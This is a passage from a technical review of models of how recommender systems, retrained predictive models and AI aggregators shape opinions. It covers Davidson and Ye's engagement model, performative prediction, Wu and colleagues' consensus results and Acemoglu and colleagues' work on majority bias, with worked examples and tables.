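Lanzetti and colleagues also leave out conversation between users. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, simulated 10,000 users who each received one fixed item and heard the population's average opinion. Starting opinions were evenly spread from −1 to 1, while the items clustered around 0. When users kept clicking at a constant rate, the distribution of opinions moved substantially toward that of the items. But opinions also changed in a version where nobody clicked, because users were still averaging their opinions with everyone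 else's. Population totals alone, whether they change or stay stable, therefore cannot establish whether a recommender influenced opinions.

### What an opinion survey can detect

Survey researchers call change in individuals gross change and change in the aggregate net change (Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen, 2023, *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys*). A poll that draws a fresh sample each time can measure only net change, so researchers have to interview the same people again to measure gross change.

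Survey data show how individual shifts can differ from population totals. Pew Research Center's *Voters rarely switch parties but recent shifts further educational racial divergence* (2020) reports on 11,077 registered American voters interviewed five times between September 2018 and July 2020. Nine percent of Republicans and Republican leaners had moved to the Democratic side, and the same share of Democrats and Democratic leaners had moved the other way. The overall balance hardly changed, even though about one voter in five had changed allegiance at some point.

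Breaking the totals down by group can reveal part of this movement. Among white voters without a college degree, 12% of Democrats had moved toward the Republicans and 6% of Republicans had moved the other way, while among white graduates the net movement was toward the Democrats. In the bell-curve example, however, the hidden shifts depend only on which item happened to come first, so no breakdown by age or education would reveal them.

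Interviewing the same people again would reveal the shifts but not their cause. The Pew figures don't link the switching to recommendation algorithms, and people changed parties before feeds existed. To attribute a shift to a platform, researchers need a comparison group whose feed works differently.

### Likes, watch time and popularity

The population result also depends on the recommender searching for the item nearest to the user. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a cruder recommender on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives everyone above 0.5 items at 1 and everyone else items at 0. With no anchor, users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 move to opposite ends of the scale, and the population splits.

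Davidson and Ye put both tendencies into one model, based on endlessly scrolling feeds such as TikTok's For You page. Opinions lie between −1 and 1, and the stances available to items are evenly spaced over the same range. At each step every user receives one item and likes it, dislikes it or does neither, depending on the distance between its stance and their opinion. By the model's formulas, users nearly always like an item at their own position, and a like is the most probable reaction up to a distance of about 0.7. Between about 0.7 and 1.4 they mostly ignore items, and beyond that they mostly dislike them.

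Watch time follows a different rule:

fraction watched = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 · x · item))

A user with an opinion of 0.6 watches 86% of an item at 0.6, 95% of an item at 1, 50% of a neutral item and 5% of an item at −1. Watch time therefore favors strong material on the user's own side, while likes favor items close to the user's opinion.

The longer users watch, the more the item influences them. If w is the fraction watched and b the platform susceptibility, the opinion becomes

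x(next) = (1 − b) · x0 + b · (w · item + (1 − w) · x(now))

In the main simulations b is 0.9, which leaves a weight of only 0.1 on the starting opinion.

The recommender gives each item a score for each user:

score = (1 − v) · (like rate + watch score) / 2 + v · popularity

The like rate and watch score come from that user's own history. The watch score rises fastest when average watch time is around a quarter of the video, a threshold taken from an empirical study of TikTok. Popularity is the item's share of all users' recent likes, and v is its weight. A softmax rule makes the chance of showing an item proportional to exp(selectivity × score). An item with a perfect score is about seven times as likely to appear as one with a score of zero when selectivity is 2, and about 1,100 times as likely when selectivity is 7.

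Davidson and Ye ran each setting 50 times, with 500 users and 1,000 steps. They compared a population centred on neutral (standard deviation 0.38) with one that began in two camps (standard deviation 0.52). They measure polarisation by spread, based on the average distance from the mean opinion, and extremity by the average squared opinion.

### Neutral populations and weak anchors

Heavy personalisation increased spread and extremity only in the population that started near neutral. The increases became large once selectivity passed 16, when spread rose by 34%. Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more susceptible to polarisation.

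Percentage changes exaggerate the contrast. The average squared opinion starts at about 0.14 in the neutral population and 0.27 in the two-camp one. The 69% increase reported earlier brings the neutral population to about 0.24, still below the two-camp population's starting level. The same recommender pushes both populations toward similar levels, which is unsurprising when starting opinions carry so little weight.

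The finding does not hold with stronger anchors. When Davidson and Ye repeated the simulations with b = 0.2, spread and extremity fell in both populations at every level of selectivity they tried. They describe these results as broadly similar to the main ones, but the finding for neutral populations is reversed.

### Why the neutral item wins

The previous section reported that a neutral item goes viral when only a few stances are available, which follows from the like formula. Suppose half the users are at 0.6 and half at −0.6, with items at −1, 0 and 1. Users like the extreme item on their own side more than 99% of the time and the one on the other side almost never, so each extreme item would get likes from about half the population. The neutral item would get likes from 85% of each group, giving it the most likes overall even though it is nobody's favourite. The popularity term then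 spreads it to everyone.

Average watch time drops to 50% in these runs, which is what the watch formula gives for a neutral item for any user. Davidson and Ye list this as a limitation, since even a neutral user watches only half of a neutral video. The neutral item becomes less dominant as the number of stances grows. With eleven stances, it was still the most popular item in their example run, but it drew only 21% of the likes.

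With four stances, no item is neutral, and the closest to neutral are at −1/3 and 1/3. One item can still go viral, and opinions then gather around an off-centre position. The spread of opinions falls, which counts as an improvement on that measure, but the average opinion moves to one side. If the population starts out balanced, the side must depend on chance, much as it depends on early clicks for a single user.

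Davidson and Ye liken two stances to American party politics and suggest that multiparty systems would be much less polarised. The analogy is weak because convergence in their model requires one item to get likes from across the whole population and a recommender that rewards it for that. Having more parties guarantees neither condition.

### When viral content brings opinions together

Davidson and Ye isolated the effect of popularity by fixing the number of stances at eleven and selectivity at 7, then raising the weight v from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. The popularity term counted likes from the last five steps. The increases in spread and extremity at low values of v, mentioned in the previous section, were largest in the neutral population. Above v = 0.5, both measures fell substantially, and the change around 0.5 was abrupt.

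The outcome also depends on how far back the recommender counts likes. If it counts only the latest step, it keeps recommending whichever item leads after the first round. With a longer memory, popularity needs a larger weight before one item can dominate. An item can also take a long time to go viral. In one run with 21 stances, the item at 0.1 went viral only after about 800 steps, and opinions then gathered around it.

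This result depends on viral items being mild. In a conference paper, *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye say they would expect an extreme viral item to radicalise users, though this never happened in their simulations. The model makes an extreme item unlikely to go viral because popularity counts likes from everyone, which puts an item that one camp likes and the other dislikes at a disadvantage. Because there is only one popularity ranking, different items also cannot go viral in different camps, except when there are just two stances. Davidson and Ye suggest that a recommender that groups similar users could change this.

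A dislike adds nothing to an item's score, so anger cannot make the item more popular either. But De Pasquale and colleagues note that people sometimes engage with content that offends or enrages them. On a platform that rewards comments of any kind, an item could become popular because half the audience hates it and comments to say so.

Davidson and Ye defend the assumption that viral content is mild by pointing to the harmless jokes and memes that spread online. But a joke about cats expresses no view on immigration, not even a moderate one, so it takes up viewing time without pulling anyone toward the centre. A model that assigns every item a stance on one issue cannot represent such a joke.

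*TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that politicians from Die Linke and the AfD, at the two ends of the German party system, consistently drew more engagement than those from centrist parties. Anger, disgust and hostility toward opposing groups were among the strongest predictors of likes, comments and shares. For political content, these results contradict the assumption that the middle position gets the most likes, but they do not show that anyone's opinion changed, because they measure only engagement.

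*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on a study in which people chose articles from ranked lists and decided how to engage with them. Many participants who called themselves moderate in general held extreme positions on the specific topic of the articles. Some of the demand for extreme material may therefore come from people whom a survey would class as moderates.

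## Retraining a model on opinions it has already shaped

The recommenders in the models so far keep running records of clicks, likes or watch time. A platform can also retrain a predictive model on batches of recent data, which the previous model has already influenced. Researchers have developed a theory of this kind of retraining since 2020, and Wu and colleagues have added people who talk to each other. Opinions move closer together in their loop but usually become more extreme in the loop of Rossi and colleagues, because the two platforms show people different things.

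### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performativity, the influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when drivers crowd onto a road because it was forecast to be clear.

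Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the data that appear once the model is in use, and retraining means

θ(next) = the candidate with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(now))

where the loss measures how far predictions miss. Each model fits the data that its predecessor produced and then produces different data itself. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

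Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends on the model's prediction. Each coin carries a mark X, either 1 or −1, and lands heads with probability ½ + (0.2 + 0.2·θ)·X, while the model predicts ½ + θ·X. Each refit under squared error sets θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.2·θ(now). A model that starts at θ = 0, predicting 50% for every coin, moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. It then correctly predicts that 75% of coins marked 1 will land heads, but only 70% would have done so without the model's influence.

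A model with θ = 1/3 is more accurate than the stable one, with an average squared error of 0.183 rather than 0.188. It predicts 83% heads for coins marked 1, but only 77% of them land heads. Its errors are still smaller because it makes the coins more lopsided, and lopsided coins are easier to predict. Retraining never reaches this model because each refit treats the latest data as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) distinguishes learning, where a model improves by fitting the data better, from steering, where it improves by moving the data to where they are easier to fit. Retraining is only learning in this sense, even though it also moves the data.

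Stability also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a stable model can be perfectly calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if every event happened with whatever probability the model predicted, a model that predicted 50% for everything would be stable and calibrated. But it would have the largest average squared error possible in this setting, while a model that predicted only 0% or 100% would always be right.

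### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is how far the data can move, in Wasserstein distance, when the model's parameters change by one unit. Smoothness limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Curvature is how sharply the loss is guaranteed to bend upward around its lowest point.

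Two models that are one unit apart produce data that differ by at most the sensitivity. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most the sensitivity times the smoothness. The greater the curvature of the loss, the less this change moves its minimum, so the two retrained models differ by at most the sensitivity times the smoothness, divided by the curvature. When that is less than one unit, every round of retraining brings the two models closer together, so retraining leads to the same model from any starting point.

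For squared error, smoothness and curvature are equal, so the condition requires a sensitivity below 1. If a prediction rises by 0.1, for example, the outcome must change by less than 0.1. The coin meets this condition easily, because each refit keeps only a fifth of any difference between two models.

Retraining can fail to settle when any of the assumptions is missing. In one of the counterexamples, a prediction of one half or more makes the outcome 0, and a lower prediction makes it 1. The population always does the opposite of what the model predicts, so each retraining flips the prediction between 1 and 0 forever.

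Abrupt responses of this kind are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a pupil gets help. When predictions influence outcomes strongly or abruptly, a single stable model may not exist, or may be computationally intractable to find. Farina and Perdomo show that a random mixture of successive models is still stable if the models come from a learning method that does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight. In the alternating example, a model refitted on all past data, rather than just the latest round, ends up predicting close to one half. The outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1, but no fixed prediction would have done better on them.

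This shows that the platform's predictions cannot be improved on the data they create. It is less reassuring for anyone interested in opinions than for the platform's statisticians, because the people behind the data may still be moving back and forth between opinions.

### Adding people who talk to each other

Wu and colleagues apply the theory to a social network where opinions range from 0 to 1. Each person starts each cycle with an opinion that is a weighted average of their innate opinion x* and the platform's prediction. The weight on the prediction, b, is the person's platform susceptibility. People then talk for some number of rounds under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, anchored to the opinion they started the cycle with rather than to their innate opinion. The platform then observes the expressed opinions and retrains.

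Wu and colleagues mostly study what they call perfect prediction, in which the new prediction for each person is the opinion that person last expressed. No real system is this accurate, but the assumption is useful because any change in opinions must then come from the loop and not from the platform's mistakes.

The two people from the earlier example have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 and a peer susceptibility of a = 0.5, and they talk until their opinions settle. In the first cycle the platform predicts their innate opinions, so they end at 0.4 and 0.6, as they would without a platform. The platform then uses 0.4 and 0.6 as its next predictions. At b = 0.5, the first person enters the second conversation at 0.3, halfway between the innate opinion of 0.2 and the prediction of 0.4, and the other person enters at 0.7. Talking again removes two thirds of the gap between them and leaves them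 at 0.433 and 0.567. The third cycle ends at 0.439 and 0.561, and the pair eventually settles at 0.44 and 0.56. At b = 0.9, they settle at about 0.486 and 0.514.

The Friedkin–Johnsen anchor normally prevents agreement by pulling people back to their initial opinions. Here the platform replaces part of that anchor with the compromise people reached in their previous conversation. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* that predictions closely track opinions formed among peers, so disagreement shrinks with every round of retraining.

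If h is the share of a gap that survives one full conversation, the gap that remains at the end is

final gap = innate gap × (1 − b) · h / (1 − b · h)

For two people who listen only to each other, h = (1 − a)/(1 + a), which is one third at a = 0.5. The table applies the formula to a pair with an innate gap of 0.6:

| Platform susceptibility b | Gap if a = 0 | Gap if a = 0.1 | Gap if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
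| 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

If people ignore each other (a = 0), the platform changes nothing, because it only returns each person's own opinion to them. If friends have even a little influence, the platform can greatly amplify the averaging between them. With a = 0.1, conversation alone reduces the gap from 0.60 to 0.49, but adding a platform with b = 0.9 reduces it to 0.19. At b = 0.1, the platform makes hardly any difference in any column.

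Another way to read the formula is that the platform has the same effect as making people discuss the matter repeatedly, with each conversation anchored to the outcome of the last instead of to their original opinions. The final opinions are a weighted average of what people would think after one such conversation, after two, after three and so on. The weights are 1 − b, (1 − b)·b, (1 − b)·b² and so on, so the average number of conversations is 1/(1 − b), or two at b = 0.5 and ten at b = 0.9.

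### How fast the loop settles, and where

Wu and colleagues prove that this loop has a unique equilibrium for every value of b, as long as the network is connected and at least one person has a peer susceptibility below 1. Opinions settle through conversation alone under the same conditions. If everyone's b is below 1, the loop also meets the weak influence requirement, because conversation only averages opinions, and so a change in the predictions shifts each person's next opinion by at most b times the largest change in any prediction.

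Convergence is slower when people are more susceptible, and the most susceptible person determines the guaranteed speed. Suppose everyone has the same susceptibility b and the platform's first predictions are all too high by the same amount. Each cycle multiplies this error by b, so removing 99% of it takes 7 cycles at b = 0.5 and 44 at b = 0.9. At b = 1 the error never shrinks, so a bad first model shifts opinions permanently.

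When everyone in a network has the same number of contacts and the same susceptibilities, the average opinion stays at the average innate opinion, and the variance of opinions falls as b rises. The variance also falls as a rises, as one would expect from conversation alone.

The average stays the same only because of this symmetry. Suppose the person at 0.2 ignores their contact entirely (a = 0), while the person at 0.8 still has a = 0.5. The first person stays at 0.2. The second ends at 0.5 without a platform, at 0.4 with b = 0.5 for both people, and at about 0.25 with b = 0.9. The loop therefore gives stubborn people more influence over everyone else. With b = 0.9, the pair's average is about 0.23, compared with 0.35 without a platform, even though the platform predicts both people perfectly and favours neither.

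The loop also erases some disagreements faster than others. Suppose there are two communities, everyone has 95% of their contacts in their own community, and a = 0.5 for all. Without a platform, 91% of the difference between the community averages remains after conversation, compared with 50% of the personal differences within each community that are unrelated to a person's contacts. At b = 0.9, these shares fall to 50% and 9%. If the communities start with averages around 0.3 and 0.7, and individuals are 0.1 above or below their community's average, the averages end up around 0.4 and 0.6, with individuals within 0.01 of them. Opinions are less spread out overall, but the two communities are far more distinct. Musco and colleagues described a similar effect for simple averaging, and here too, whether polarisation has increased depends on how it is measured.

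As b approaches 1, even the differences between communities disappear and the whole population reaches consensus. Wu and colleagues prove this for any connected network in which everyone's peer susceptibility is strictly between 0 and 1. The result covers networks in which plain averaging might never settle, such as the pair who swap opinions forever. Two people with a = 0 and different innate opinions would prevent consensus, because each would only ever receive their own view.

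Consensus is a limiting result, and the limit is remote, since a platform susceptibility of 0.9 already means that nine tenths of the opinion a person brings to a conversation comes from the platform's prediction. Wu and colleagues call valid empirical estimates of platform effects an important next step. Until those exist, the model better supports the claim that accurate prediction strengthens peer influence than any claim about the size of the effect.

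### A simulation on a real network

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on data from Pokec, an online social network with more than 1.6 million public profiles. For a connected group of 2,163 people, they estimated each person's innate opinion on smoking from what that person had written about it. A language-processing model turned the rest of the profile information into features the platform could use for predictions. The simulated platform observed 80% of the people and trained on them to predict the rest. It retrained 30 times, with 100 rounds of conversation before each retraining.

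They compared four ways of predicting opinions: perfect prediction, the average opinion, a linear regression and a small neural network. Under all four, the variance of opinions approached zero over the 30 rounds, falling below both its innate level and the level that conversation alone would have produced. In a separate calculation with perfect prediction, the final variance fell steadily as b rose, although people in this network have very different numbers of contacts.

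The settings favoured this result because they made the simulated people respond strongly to the platform and only slightly to their friends. Susceptibility to the platform was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.9, while susceptibility to peers centred on about 0.1. The network and the remarks about smoking are real, but the opinion changes were simulated.

Of the four predictors, only perfect prediction isolates the amplification of conversation. A platform that assigns everyone the average opinion pulls people together even if they never speak to each other. In the two-person example, predicting 0.5 for both people at b = 0.9 would reduce the gap from 0.60 to 0.06 without any conversation. A regression has a similar effect whenever people with different opinions have similar profiles. Through these imperfect models, a person's opinion can also influence people they have no connection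 to.

The neural network was less predictable than the other methods. In some further simulations with it, opinions diverged or showed no clear trend, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether it is stable. Convergence proofs that assume perfect prediction therefore do not necessarily apply to the kind of model that platforms are likely to use.

*How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026), by two of the three researchers, makes the bolder claim that the framework exposes "a primary driver of unexplained homogenization observed in networks". The theory describes a possible driver, but calling it a primary one would require evidence that opinions on real platforms have converged and that retraining explains more of the convergence than shared news or ordinary conversation does.

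### Why clicks lead to extremity and accurate predictions to agreement

In the single-user model of Rossi and colleagues, every item is at −1 or +1, so the user always sees something at least as strong as their own view. Suppose the recommender could instead show an item that exactly matched the user's current opinion. Putting x in place of the item in the update rule gives

x(next) = p · x0 + (m + r) · x(now)

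and the opinion settles at x0, where it started, whenever p is above zero. A user whom earlier recommendations had moved from 0.3 to 0.60 would drift back, covering 15% of the remaining distance with each item at p = 0.15. Early clicks would no longer decide anything.

The two loops are the ends of a continuous range. Let the platform show each person an item c times as far from neutral as their own opinion, on the scale from −1 to 1. For a person without contacts, the opinion settles at

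x = (1 − b) · x* / (1 − b · c)

as long as b·c is below 1 and the item stays on the scale. Take x* = 0.3 and b = 0.5, which gives the starting opinion and the feed equal weight in the long run, as in the running example of the single-user model. With c = 1 the person stays at 0.3. With c = 1.2 they end at 0.375, and with c = 1.5 at 0.6. With c = 2 the opinion keeps rising until the items reach the end of the scale at 1, and it stops at 0.65. A long unbroken run of +1 items leads to the same value in the model of Rossi and colleagues.

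Contacts make people harder to push apart. In the original pair, on the scale from 0 to 1, conversation shrinks any gap to a third of its size. To avoid bringing the two closer, the platform would have to show each person items three times as far from the midpoint as that person's opinion. For opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, those items are at 0.2 and 0.8, which are the pair's innate opinions. Milder items bring the two closer together than conversation alone would, and more extreme items move them further apart.

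So the outcome depends on whether the platform has a reason to exaggerate. Under perfect prediction it has no reason to, because exaggerating would make its predictions less accurate on the data it has just collected. A platform that maximizes clicks has a reason to exaggerate if people respond more to stronger material on their own side, but not if they prefer the items closest to their own opinion.

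Both loops end up with a stable model, one that doesn't change when refitted to the data it produces. In the click-driven loop, the user in the running example comes to prefer whichever position leads, so refitting the click rates leaves that position in the lead. This loop therefore has two stable models, while the condition of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees exactly one. The loop fails that condition because a tiny change in the estimated click rates can switch the feed from 95% on one side to 95% on the other.

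### What survives when the model's influence is strong

Requiring influence to be weak seems unrealistic for a platform that decides what people see. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) drops this requirement and instead assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In one of the paper's examples, how long people watch a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform displays videos more prominently when it expects people to watch them longer.

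Let S be the part due to quality and k the strength of the feedback, so that the average watch time is S + k · prediction. Hardt adds a penalty of d times the squared prediction to the squared error. Such a penalty is called regularisation, and its usual purpose is to stop a model from fitting noise. Retraining then follows the rule

prediction(next) = (S + k · prediction(now)) / (1 + d)

Its fixed point is S / (1 + d − k), and predictions converge to it from any starting point if the absolute value of k is less than 1 + d. The platform can therefore make predictions converge, however strong the feedback is, by setting a large enough penalty.

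An invented case shows how this works. Video A is better than video B, with S = 3 minutes against 2, but the first model badly underrates A. The feedback is strong, at k = 2, and the penalty is either 3 or 0:

| Round | A, penalty 3 | B, penalty 3 | A, no penalty | B, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 5.50 | 3 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 3.25 | 9 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 21 | 94 |
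| 4 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 45 | 190 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 93 | 382 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 1.00 | none | none |

Without the penalty, the predictions grow without limit and the worse video, B, stays ahead forever. With it, A overtakes B in the fifth round, and the predictions settle in the correct proportion of 3 to 2, but they are too low. At the fixed point, the model predicts 1.5 minutes for A, while people watch it for 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6 minutes.

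For a feed, the order of items may be all that matters, so Hardt also studies a platform that rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Under the same uniform feedback, this platform recovers the signal's proportions at any positive feedback strength, unless the first model is the exact reverse of the signal. Recovery is slower when the feedback is stronger.

In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on item quality, but repeated retraining still settles on quality. If S is 0.1 times quality and k = 0.9, no penalty is needed, because the fixed point is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) times quality, which equals quality itself. But each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so a platform would need 44 rounds to remove 99% of the initial error.

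The platform can measure the feedback from three successive models. The second change in a prediction divided by the first equals k/(1 + d). For video A with the penalty, the predictions 0, 0.75 and 1.125 give changes of 0.75 and 0.375, so the ratio is 0.5. Since 1 + d = 4, k = 0.5 × 4 = 2. The platform can then calculate that S = 3 without waiting for the predictions to settle.

The estimate relies on S and k staying the same from round to round. Opinions also change because of elections, wars and prices, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies retraining under such outside changes. Hardt shows that the first model's influence on predictions still vanishes if the feedback stays below 1 + d by a fixed margin, but the ratio of successive changes no longer gives k.

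None of this shows that the feedback loop leaves opinions unchanged. Hardt assumes a stable signal and proves that retraining can find it. A video's quality plausibly stays the same while the platform retrains, but the recommendations may be changing viewers' opinions. A platform could rank videos perfectly by quality and still greatly change its viewers' politics. Hardt's result also requires the response to predictions to be proportional, whereas the click-driven recommender switches abruptly.

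Even in the loop of Wu and colleagues, where innate opinions never change, conversation has already altered the part of the data that does not depend on the model, so that part is not the innate opinion. At b = 0.5, the platform sees the gap between the two people go from 0.200 to 0.133 to 0.122. The ratio of the changes is one sixth, the product of b = 1/2 and h = 1/3, but the platform cannot work out the two factors separately from these data. A pair with innate opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, a = 0.2 and b = 0.25 would produce the same gaps if the platform again started with predictions of 0.2 and 0.8. Both pairs end at 0.44 and 0.56, but the loop and the conversation together have moved each person by 0.24 in the first pair and by 0.04 in the second.

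## Influence that travels through a shared model

A platform that predicts perfectly shows each person the opinion they last expressed. A real platform also has to estimate the opinions of people it has little data on, using the people it has more data on. Opinions can then pass between people who have never met and have no contacts in common.

### Predicting people from other people

Wu and colleagues study a very simple guess. Their platform observes only some of the population. It predicts each observed person's opinion perfectly, and for everyone else it predicts the observed group's average. An unobserved person who ignores their peers completely (a = 0) then settles at

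x = (1 − b) · x* + b · (average expressed opinion of the observed group)

Suppose the platform observes the pair from the earlier examples, with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1 and a = b = 0.5. Their average stays at 0.5. Dora, whom the platform does not observe, has no contacts, an innate opinion of 0.9 and b = 0.5. She ends at 0.70, although she would have stayed at 0.9 if the platform had observed her. If the first person's innate opinion were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the pair's average would be 0.7 and Dora would end at 0.80. A change of 0.4 in that person's innate opinion therefore shifts Dora's opinion by 0.1, even though the two have no contact.

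With thousands of observed people, a change in one person would hardly affect the average. But a group large enough to shift the average moves every unobserved person who is susceptible to the platform. This influence does not depend on distance in the network, whereas ordinary peer influence weakens with each step.

It can also stop people who ignore their peers from preventing consensus. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens if those people are unobserved, everyone has b = 1, and all the observed people listen to their peers at least a little. Dora would then end at 0.5 with the others.

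In the matching simulation on the Pokec network, Wu and colleagues picked an unobserved person and set both their innate opinion and their peer susceptibility to 0. They then changed the innate opinions of a random 10% of the observed people, about 170, to 1. With linear regression as the predictor, the chosen person's opinion settled at a different level than before. It also did so when the platform predicted the average, but the neural network again produced no clear trend.

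Regression spreads influence less evenly than an average does. Its prediction for a stranger is still a weighted sum of the observed opinions, but the weights depend on people's profiles, and some can be negative. Suppose support for a policy is 0.2 at age 30 and 0.4 at age 50, so a regression on age predicts 0.6 at age 70. If support among the 30-year-olds rises to 0.3, the prediction for the 70-year-olds falls to 0.5, so the platform pushes them in the opposite direction.

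### An AI aggregator in the DeGroot model

A chatbot is a shared model in a stronger sense, because many people consult it directly and its training data include what many people write. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study whether such a system helps a population find the truth in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026). In their model, each person tries to estimate an unknown quantity and starts with one private estimate, equal to the truth plus random error. No further information arrives. The estimates are equally reliable, so the benchmark is their simple average.

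People then average their opinions under the DeGroot rule, but they also consult an AI aggregator, which blends everyone's current opinions into a single output y:

x_i(next) = (1 − b_i) · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(now) + b_i · y(now)

y(next) = (1 − f) · y(now) + f · Σ_j u_j · x_j(now)

The training weight u_j is how much person j's opinions count in the training data, and these weights add up to 1. People who post more may have larger ones. Reliance, b_i, is how far person i moves toward the aggregator's output, so it plays the part of platform susceptibility. The updating speed f is the fraction of the output that current opinions replace in each round. (Acemoglu and colleagues use ρ for 1 − f, so a low ρ means fast updating.)

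Everyone eventually agrees, with or without the aggregator, so the aggregator cannot reduce long-run diversity here or split the population into camps. It only changes what people end up agreeing on. The learning gap measures the error in that consensus as its distance from the plain average of the private estimates.

The consensus has an exact formula:

consensus = (u + zW) · x(0) / (1 + sum of z), where z = f · u · (I − (I − B)W)⁻¹

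Here u is the row of training weights, W is the table of weights between people, x(0) is the private estimates, and B holds the reliances on its diagonal. Tracing the aggregator's output back to its sources shows what z measures. The trail leads to person j with probability u_j. That person's opinion came from the aggregator with probability b_j and otherwise from one of their contacts, from whom the trail continues in the same way. Each entry of z is f times the expected number of visits to that person before the trail returns to the aggregator. A person can therefore influence the consensus through the training data or through contacts whose opinions enter the training data.

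### A majority and a minority

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the formula to a majority and a minority group, where people are more likely to have contacts in their own group. Let n be the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority, and let H, the homophily, be how many times more likely a tie is within a group than between groups. With n = 2 and H = 5, majority members give 91% of their weight to their own group and minority members give 71% to theirs.

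Without an aggregator, a group's influence is proportional to its total number of contacts, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cora. The majority therefore has 22/29, or 76%, of the influence, although it makes up 67% of the population. If the majority's private estimates average 1 and the minority's average 0, the consensus is 0.759 instead of 0.667, a learning gap of 0.092.

When both groups rely on the aggregator equally, the consensus lies between the majority's share of the training weight and 0.759, the value the network would produce alone. A training share above 0.759 therefore increases the error. This threshold rises with homophily toward 0.8, because in an almost completely segregated network the majority has twice as many people, each with twice as many contacts, so its influence approaches four times the minority's.

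This explains the majority-bias condition that Acemoglu and colleagues prove. If the majority's share of the training weight exceeds n²/(n² + 1), which is 0.8 when the majority is twice the size of the minority, the aggregator worsens learning at every level of homophily, every updating speed and every common level of reliance. The learning gap also grows as the groups become more segregated. With a training share of 0.9 and b = f = 0.5, it rises from 0.195 at H = 5 to 0.222 at H = 20.

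### Why fast updating is fragile

Training weights proportional to group size are a safe choice when both groups rely on the aggregator equally. The consensus then lies between 0.667 and the value the network would produce alone, so the aggregator always reduces the error. The same weights may not be safe when one group uses the aggregator more than the other.

The table shows the learning gap for H = 5 and f = 0.5. Groups that use the aggregator have a reliance of 0.5, and the others ignore it. The aggregator improves learning wherever the gap is below 0.092.

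| Majority's share of training weight | Both groups use it | Only the majority uses it | Only the minority uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.195 | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| 0.67 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.123 |
| 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

Proportional weights fail if only the minority uses the aggregator. The majority already had too much influence, and minority members now replace conversations in which it had 29% of the weight with an output in which it has 67%. Equal weights fix this case but overcorrect in the other two. Giving the majority 54% of the weight narrowly works in all three columns, but it fails if the minority ignores the aggregator and the majority relies on it almost completely. In that case, the majority needs at least 61%.

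Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that improve learning across a range of homophily and for every combination of reliance in the two groups. They prove that a meaningful range of such weights exists below a threshold speed but not above it. The proof covers cases where the range of homophily starts above 2n and extends beyond 20n, and it shows that no weights work if f is 0.5 or more.

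The threshold can be far lower than that. For groups in a 2 to 1 ratio and homophily anywhere from 5 to 50, the formulas in the proof give a threshold of about f = 0.016. At that speed, the aggregator needs 43 rounds of conversation to replace half of its original output.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the result by feedback. A fast aggregator closely tracks current opinions, which already overrepresent the majority, and feeds the distortion back to the population. A slow one responds to a longer history. The result also has a simpler cause in the model. The aggregator's first output comes from the private estimates, before conversation has distorted them, and a slow aggregator keeps repeating that output. As f approaches 0, the consensus approaches the training-weighted average of those estimates, and the network's effect on it disappears.

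That advantage depends on assuming that nothing new happens after the start. If the truth changed, or if people kept learning, a slow aggregator would keep repeating outdated answers. The test is also severe, because an aggregator must succeed even when one group ignores it and the other believes almost nothing else. Acemoglu and colleagues show that some training weights always help if the designers know the homophily and the reliance in each group. The theorem is best read as showing that fast systems aren't guaranteed to help, not that they usually do harm.

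### Giving the minority more weight

A developer might deliberately give the minority more than half of the training weight to offset the majority's advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, if both groups' reliance is equal and low enough, this helps only at intermediate levels of homophily. The next table gives an example with a training share of 0.3 for the majority, b = 0.1 and f = 0.5:

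| Homophily H | Learning gap without aggregator | Learning gap with aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.039 |
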